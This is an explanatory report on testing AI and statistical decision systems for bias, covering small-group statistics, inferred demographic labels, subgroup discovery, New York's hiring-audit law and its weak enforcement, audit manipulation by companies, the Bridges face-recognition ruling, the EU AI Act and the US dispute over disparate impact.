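Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Suppose a company hires 5% of all applicants. If it rejects all 58 applicants from one group, chance alone would produce that outcome slightly more than 5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it has to reject at least six members of a group of ten before the difference is significant, or eight if it rejects 40% overall. An auditor can use these limits to decide how much data to collect, but a group below the limit may still be suffering discrimination.

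### Borrowing strength from related groups

A tester can improve the estimate for a small group by drawing on data about other groups. The group's own average is unbiased but varies a lot by chance, while the average for everybody is stable but ignores differences between groups. A method called shrinkage mixes the two:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

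Here n is the number of cases in the group, σ² is the variance of individual results, and τ is the typical distance between a group's true rate and the overall rate. Suppose the overall error rate is 20%, τ is 5 percentage points, and a group's measured rate is 40%. If the group has 10 cases, w is 0.14 and the estimate is 23%. If it has 400 cases, w is 0.86 and the estimate is 37%.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to intersectional groups. Its model treats the error rate for women over 64, for example, as a sum of effects shared by everyone, by all women, and by everyone over 64, plus an effect specific to women over 64. Data on younger women and older men therefore help estimate the rate for older women. To weight these effects, SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts how far off the estimates will be without requiring the true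 rates. It does not need to set data aside for tuning, which matters when data are scarce.

To test SureMap, Khodak and colleagues took large datasets and treated each group's average over all the data as the truth, leaving out groups with fewer than 40 cases. They then drew small random samples and measured how close each method's estimates came to those averages. On hospital records of diabetes patients and on a language model's predictions of people's incomes, SureMap was significantly more accurate than the groups' own sample averages, the overall sample average and two earlier methods. It helped small groups most. On speech recognition, it did about as well as one of the earlier methods.

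SureMap can also combine results from several customers who use the same model. They need to share only summary figures, such as each group's average and size, so individual records stay private. In one experiment, Khodak and colleagues trained a model to predict incomes in California and evaluated it in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's estimates had roughly half the error of each group's own average in a typical state, and were worse in only two of the 50 places. On both multi-customer datasets, adding results from just one other customer improved the estimates.

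Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards finding less disparity, because it pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards those for the rest. The risk is greatest when a system performs badly for one particular combination of characteristics. In the UK police test at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Adding the average effects of sex and ethnicity would give about 6% and 4%. SureMap allows for effects specific to a combination, but with only a few cases it may pull the estimates towards these misleading figures. Testers who use it should therefore also publish confidence intervals and each group's own average.

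### Inferring ethnicity from a name and address

These methods all require the tester to know who belongs to which group, but testers often lack this information. People may decline to give it, testers who reuse old files cannot ask the people in them, and privacy law restricts collecting sensitive data. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

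American lenders and regulators have often estimated race from surnames and addresses. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates them with figures for the neighbourhood. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 40,000 of its White residents. The method multiplies 0.6 by 1/10,000 and 0.4 by 1/40,000, which gives odds of six to one, or an 86% chance, that someone with that surname and address is Black. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

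Random mistakes in these labels shrink a measured gap. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of White ones. If 80% of the people labelled Black are Black, and 95% of those labelled White are White, the measured refusal rates are 26% and 11%. The gap falls from 20 points to 15. In general, with two groups,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of each label that are correct. If both were 50%, the measured gap would be zero however large the true gap was.

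Mistakes related to the outcome can exaggerate a gap instead. Suppose the lender refuses 10% of its 900 White applicants, 40% of its 50 Black applicants from mainly Black areas, and 20% of its 50 Black applicants from mixed areas. If the method labels everyone in the mixed areas White, the measured refusal rates are 40% for Black applicants and 10.5% for White applicants, a gap of almost 30 points when the true gap is 20.

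An auditor can check for both problems by asking a sample of applicants for their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the inferred labels, separately for people the lender accepted and people it refused. Without this check, the auditor may not even know whether the inferred labels overstate or understate the gap between groups.

### What broad categories conceal

Accurate labels can also hide a gap if they are too broad. In the UK police test, "Asian" covered people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, and "Black" covered people of African, Caribbean and other Black backgrounds. Asian volunteers had a false positive rate of 4.0% at a threshold of 0.8. That could mean 4% in every subgroup, or 1% for two-thirds of the volunteers and 10% for the rest. The 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity had no separate published rate.

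Splitting the categories would have brought back the problem of small samples. The 98 Asian volunteers would make four groups of about 25, and even a group with no observed errors could have a true error rate of up to 12%, counting each person once. A tester who wants finer categories has to plan for them when recruiting.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Without demographic labels, researchers can still search for groups on which a program performs poorly, as Bissoto and colleagues did with their 15 subgroups of X-rays. They used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. An algorithm then grouped X-rays that looked similar and had similar scores from the program that screened for enlarged hearts. The researchers used one set of images to form the subgroups and another to measure the error rates.

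| | 15 discovered subgroups | 17 groups defined by patient and image records |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Enlarged hearts found | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in enlarged hearts found | 7 | 6 |

These differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. However, the significance tests counted each image separately, and the collection often includes a front and a side view of the same patient, so there were probably fewer independent cases than images.

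Nobody knows the right subgroups for real X-rays, so Bissoto and colleagues also built a version of the dataset with known ones. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to some images, mostly ones showing enlarged hearts, and trained a new program that learned to rely on these marks. The algorithm separated all four combinations of tag and lines without any information about which images had them. This is encouraging, but the marks were deliberately easy to pick out.

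A search like this can also find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. If a tester splits 10,000 cases at random into 100 groups of 100, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them, the worst group will typically have an error rate of about 18%. Measuring the groups again on new cases, as Bissoto and colleagues did, removes most of this effect, because a group that had a high error rate by chance is unlikely to have one again.

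New cases do not help when the grouping itself creates the gap. In the subgroup made up almost entirely of X-rays that the program had flagged, it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones. Any program would show this pattern in such a group, even if it treated every kind of patient equally.

The subgroups an audit finds also depend on its tools. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were now linked to lung disease, up from none. A new subgroup of older patients appeared, in which the program found only 17% of the enlarged hearts, and the link with high body mass index disappeared. An auditor who ran only one version would have missed either the older patients or those with high body mass index.

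*FairTree* (2026) tested a different subgroup search on simulated data with known gaps. In samples of 500, one statistical test usually detected the gap even when the affected group made up 20% of the cases, while another had low power whatever the group's size. A search that finds no gap may therefore have missed one because of the test it used.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to use the subgroups to improve the program. One subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers, so they retrained the program to do better on that subgroup. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on enlarged and normal hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker images. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance.

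The researchers could not explain some subgroups. In one, the program found 22% of the enlarged hearts, and no recorded characteristic was strongly linked to the group. They suggest sending patients from such groups to a specialist because the program is known to perform poorly on them. This is sensible if the weakness persists in new patients, but a hospital still needs demographic records to find out whether it mainly affects one sex, age group or ethnic group.

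## Audits required by law and what they have shown

Researchers and public laboratories chose the data and measures for most well-known bias tests, but when a law requires an audit, the company being tested usually pays the auditor and supplies the data. The most detailed record of legally required audits comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

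### What New York's law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The software has to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law can cover a program that screens CVs at the first stage, but not one that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet applicants.

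An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

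The auditor has to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the ratio compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and the employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores.

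| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 48 / 52 = 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 6 / 14 = 0.43 |

For a scoring tool, the auditor has to publish only the first ratio, although the second describes what happened to the applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues criticised this measure in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law came into force. They argued that neither this measure nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules reliably detects bias, because each ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits.

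An impact ratio also does not measure accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are suitable. A tool selects 50 men, 45 of them suitable, but picks 50 women at random, 25 of them suitable. The impact ratio is 1 because the tool selects men and women at the same rate, yet it rejects 10% of the suitable men and 50% of the suitable women.

The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one, though other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors do not have to examine age or disability.

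### The four-fifths rule with few applicants

Readers of these audits generally compare the ratios with 0.8, the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. With few applicants, a ratio can easily fall below that by chance. If ten men and ten women apply, and each person has a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen.

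The rule has the opposite weakness in very large groups, where it can pass a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. For example, if an employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,250 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.85, which passes.

An auditor can add a significance test. If the two groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, then

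z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A z-score of 1.96 or more is statistically significant. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.6 but z is only 0.9. If it selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.6 but z is 9.1.

New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and it does not require a significance test. The 2% rule is a poor way to deal with small samples. An auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure well, while an auditor with data on 200 would have to report a ratio for a group of four.

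### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that theirs falls outside the law. The definition depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output, so two companies could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see that weight, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The study calls this null compliance.

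Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. The published audits may therefore look better than the unpublished ones. In the 13 distinct reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every public audit. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' 96%, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. All of the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

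Many reports contained too little information to judge the tool. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool was used for. More than half contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old audit could compare the two.

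The city allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few records. About a sixth of the reports relied on such data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce equal rates for every group, whatever the real software does.

Most audits used records of real applicants, but 83% lacked the race or sex of some of them. The city bars auditors from inferring these from names or other data, which avoids one source of error but leaves the gaps unfilled. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate must lie between

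s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 known Black applicants, the highest group's rate was also 50%, and 100 applicants did not state their race. The published impact ratio would be 1. If all 100 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

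### One vendor, many employers

An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if the jobs are not similar. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling makes the sample larger, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If one company selects 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants, and another selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants, the pooled impact ratio is 1, even though the ratio at the second company is 0.6.

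Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured how much pooling can hide. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from the vendor pymetrics, which screened applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. Pymetrics allowed the research but could not change or block it.

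Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by the company's staff had also found no gap large enough to cause concern. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because US guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. They counted a position as showing a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of positions.

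| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Combining positions by occupation type also hid the problem in nearly every case. Bana compares this to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (interview in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

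Pymetrics's games included no questions about race, and the company tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In an earlier study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. These measures were evidently not enough to prevent gaps among real applicants.

Most applicants had not stated their race, so the analysis covers a minority of them and leaves out positions where too few stated it. Bommasani and colleagues think the analysis understates the total harm. They did not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they cannot show that the software misjudged anyone. The results are strong evidence against relying on pooled ratios, but they do not establish that each low ratio was unlawful.

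Even a separate audit for each job may cover only part of the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine only the software or the whole decision, including how recruiters use the software's recommendations.

### Weak enforcement, and a new commissioner

The enforcing department relied on complaints, but applicants can seldom tell whether an employer has broken the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council that it had received few complaints, lacked expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed.

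In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

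The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Both work for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

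That stance may be changing. The department now has more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but neither the study nor the changes at the department alter what an audit has to measure.

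### Passing by choosing what the auditor sees

A company that controls an audit of its system can choose which data, measure or model version the audit uses, and so pass without making the system fairer.

Suppose an employer's software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. The employer gives the auditor a sample that leaves out 300 of the rejected women. In that sample, 300 of 700 women were selected, or 43%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. If the employer also leaves out 300 men, half of them selected, the sample has equal numbers of men and women, and the men's selection rate is still 50%.

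*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports that a company can construct a sample that meets a fairness target when the full data do not, and that still looks representative in statistical tests. An auditor who compares the sample with what is known about all the applicants may therefore not detect the manipulation. The paper recommends that auditors choose the sample themselves and make it large, because a large sample leaves less room for undetectable changes.

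It can be legal for a company to choose which measure of bias it reports. In the example of 500 men and 500 women, a company could report the ratio of 0.92 at the median and omit the ratio of 0.43 among the people it interviewed. It could also pool its results with those of other employers, or report results for a threshold it does not use.

Switching models is harder to catch. If an auditor sends test applications through a special connection, the company can answer them with a fair model and use a different one for real applicants. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only this connection cannot detect the switch. It proposes comparing the answers with a second source, even an imperfect one. For example, an auditor could ask real applicants what decisions they received. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*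 (2025) instead has the auditor check the answers against prior knowledge of the correct ones.

Another defence is to hide which cases the auditor will check. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company must supply a decision for each. The auditor then reads a selection of these decisions using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which ones were read. The company therefore cannot improve only the decisions that will be checked.

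The company still knows the large set, and could treat everyone in it fairly and everyone else as before. Using a set that resembles the real applicants helps prevent this, and the order of questions may help too. Suppose the set contains 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the software selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. The company could equalise the rates by changing 20 decisions in the small group. If the auditor makes the company commit to its answers for the small group first, the company would have to turn 180 acceptances in the large group into rejections to equalise the rates, which an auditor is more likely to notice.

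Auditors could also ask for a cryptographic proof that the model meets a fairness standard. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reviews this defence among others. This research shows that manipulation is possible but does not show that it is common. New York's published audits have more ordinary faults, such as random test data and missing groups, which better rules could fix without cryptography.

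### Bridges and the duty to check police software

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that a public body cannot simply trust its supplier. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, after the force apparently scanned him with live face recognition in Cardiff, once while he was out shopping and again at a protest. The court found that the force had acted unlawfully.

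The court ruled against the police force partly because it had breached the public sector equality duty, a part of the Equality Act that requires public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The force had never tried to find out, either directly or through an independent check, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The software's maker would not reveal the training data, for commercial reasons. The court found the maker's refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not hand its duty over to a company.

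The force argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software, since people make mistakes too. The force had analysed its alerts by sex and ethnicity, but it had deleted the images of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so it could not say how often the software wrongly flagged members of each group.

The court found that the force had broken the law by failing to investigate whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased. The duty requires a public body to investigate possible discrimination and take it seriously, but not to achieve equal error rates. The court also found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate.

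Police and the Home Office have since commissioned laboratory tests, which found large gaps between groups in the national database software at some settings. In November 2026 the Home Office said it would make clear that police technology must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The planned watchdog would monitor forces and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction to stop a force from using a system. A legal code would set standards for police, and a separate one would cover private users such as shops.

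The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes these as proposals for a future statute, so the equality duty and the existing patchwork of laws still apply for now. Independent testing would fix the failure in *Bridges*. How much it protects people will depend on details the announcement leaves open, including how large a gap counts as bias and whether the tests must use the same pictures and thresholds as police.

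### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers who want to sell a high-risk system must first check the data they use to train and test it for biases that could lead to discrimination. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and many uses of face recognition. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider the places and settings where people will use the system.

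A high-risk system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer states in the system's instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, developers assess their own compliance, so they will have much the same freedom to choose measures as companies in New York.

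European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, which makes testing for bias difficult. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use the specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must then protect the records, limit who sees them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The limit on sharing could make it harder for outsiders to repeat a developer's test.

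The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

### The dispute over disparate impact in the United States

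American policy has moved away from testing for unequal outcomes. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The new credit rule followed in 2026, as did the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

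Congress wrote disparate impact into the federal employment discrimination statute in 1991, so an agency cannot abolish it in employment law. New York City's own rules define its impact ratios, so the ratios would still apply if the federal guidelines were withdrawn.

Colorado has also scaled back its requirements. A law it passed in 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unjustified disparate impact, and to assess their systems every year. The state first delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. An explanation may help a person correct a mistake in their own case, but it doesn't show whether the system rejects their group more often.

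Supporters of disparate-impact rules argue that intent is hard to prove and that a practice can do harm without it. In *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court case, a power company required a high school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and it had not shown that these requirements were relevant to the work. Software makes this argument stronger because a model has no intent in the ordinary sense, and the pymetrics games produced racial gaps without using race. An employer can still defend a practice that the job requires, so the rule does not demand equal results.

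Opponents reply that groups can differ in relevant qualifications for reasons an employer did not cause, and that proving a practice necessary is expensive and uncertain. A cautious employer may decide it is safer to adjust its decisions by race, which is itself discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, did this when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored well enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

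The disagreement depends partly on what employers do when they find a gap. Removing a requirement that the job does not need, as *Griggs* encouraged, opens the job to more people who can do it, whereas adjusting results to reach a ratio of 0.8 may treat individuals unfairly without making the test better at identifying good workers. An impact ratio is therefore more useful as a reason to examine a hiring tool than as a target. That examination needs evidence of how well the tool's scores predict job performance for each group, which New York's audits do not collect.
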